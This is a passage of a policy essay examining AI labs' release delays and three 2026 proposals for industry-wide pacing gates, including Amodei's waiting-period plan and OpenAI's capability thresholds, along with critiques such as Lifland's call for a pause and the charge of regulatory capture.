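The stock market listing gave Anthropic reasons to move quickly. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He doubted that such a company should set the pace for everyone, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after it went public, when the news could no longer affect the offering price.

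Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that shareholders do not always punish caution, since it covers only one morning's trading in a new and volatile stock. They may see a serious accident as a bigger threat to their money than a six-week delay.

Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to settle the matter. Apart from the delay to adult content, which was partly because of money and priorities, the companies' delays in 2026 mostly lasted weeks or a couple of months. None shows whether a lab would withhold a finished model for six months while a rival sold an equally good one.

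### Proposals for shared gates

If no lab can be expected to wait long alone, the obvious remedy is to require all of them to wait. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 try to do this in different ways. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July, had 1,134 signatures from staff at AI companies. Amodei set out principles for legislation in November, and OpenAI published its own proposal the same day.

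| Proposal | What brings it into force | What labs would have to do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No trigger yet | Nothing yet. It asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development | Governments, by later agreement |
| Amodei's plan, November | A new model much stronger than the last | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to help build the next, and accept risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the company | The US government, which could block risky training |
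| OpenAI's proposal, November | A series of capability thresholds | Show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold | Not specified |

The letter is mainly about how labs can check on one another. Companies can't keep a conditional promise unless they can check whether rivals are keeping theirs, so they need tools for checking before they can make an agreement. This makes the letter's proposal the least demanding for now, and possibly the most useful for a later treaty.

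*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies on enforcement. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, faster and faster. In an invented example, a lab takes 60 days to build each model and needs the previous model's help to start. Without a wait, it produces about six generations a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces that to about five, a 60-day wait to about three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three.

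Anthropic therefore accepts a short wait on its own and asks for one four to six times as long if the law binds everyone. The payoff table gives a good reason for this difference. But a waiting period is a safety gate only if the lab must show something at the end, because time can pass without any safeguard improving. So the assessments and outside tests matter more than the exact number of days.

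OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is closer to a gate in form. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

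That is too harsh, since any safety gate has a limit that moves when safeguards improve. But the proposal still lacks a bar for safeguards and someone to apply it. Perplexity would also be an awkward trigger. Scores are comparable only if every lab tests on the same text and no model has seen it in training. And reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could build a more dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

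OpenAI has suggested some of the missing parts elsewhere. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on capability, with voluntary industry standards in the meantime.

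Some critics think all this is far too little. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a kind of pledge to pause, but it depends on the company changing its mind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

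Lifland's point about the lead is hard to answer because a US law can change the incentives of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not those of a Chinese lab. A long wait in the US would therefore eventually recreate the original problem between countries. This objection is weaker against a wait of a few months, which would still give labs more time to build safeguards than they have now.

### The charge of regulatory capture

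According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to serve themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge has some merit, because audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators are expensive whatever a company's size, and Anthropic can afford them far more easily than a start-up. Leading companies that agree to slow down together may also protect their position.

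Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already acknowledged that Anthropic was accused of this for supporting regulation, and said it had argued for well-considered rules anyway. The waiting period is also an odd way to shut out competitors, because it would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give everyone else time to catch up. Anthropic's policy recommends that any outside oversight try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

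The support of several large companies doesn't settle the question, because labs that sincerely want everyone to wait would ask for enforcement, and so would labs that want to keep newcomers out. The details of a law would be better evidence. If it applied only to models above a stated level of ability, and an independent body set the bar, a start-up would face no extra costs until it had built something as dangerous as the leaders' models. If the leading companies wrote the tests and every developer had to pay for them, Sacks would have a much stronger case.
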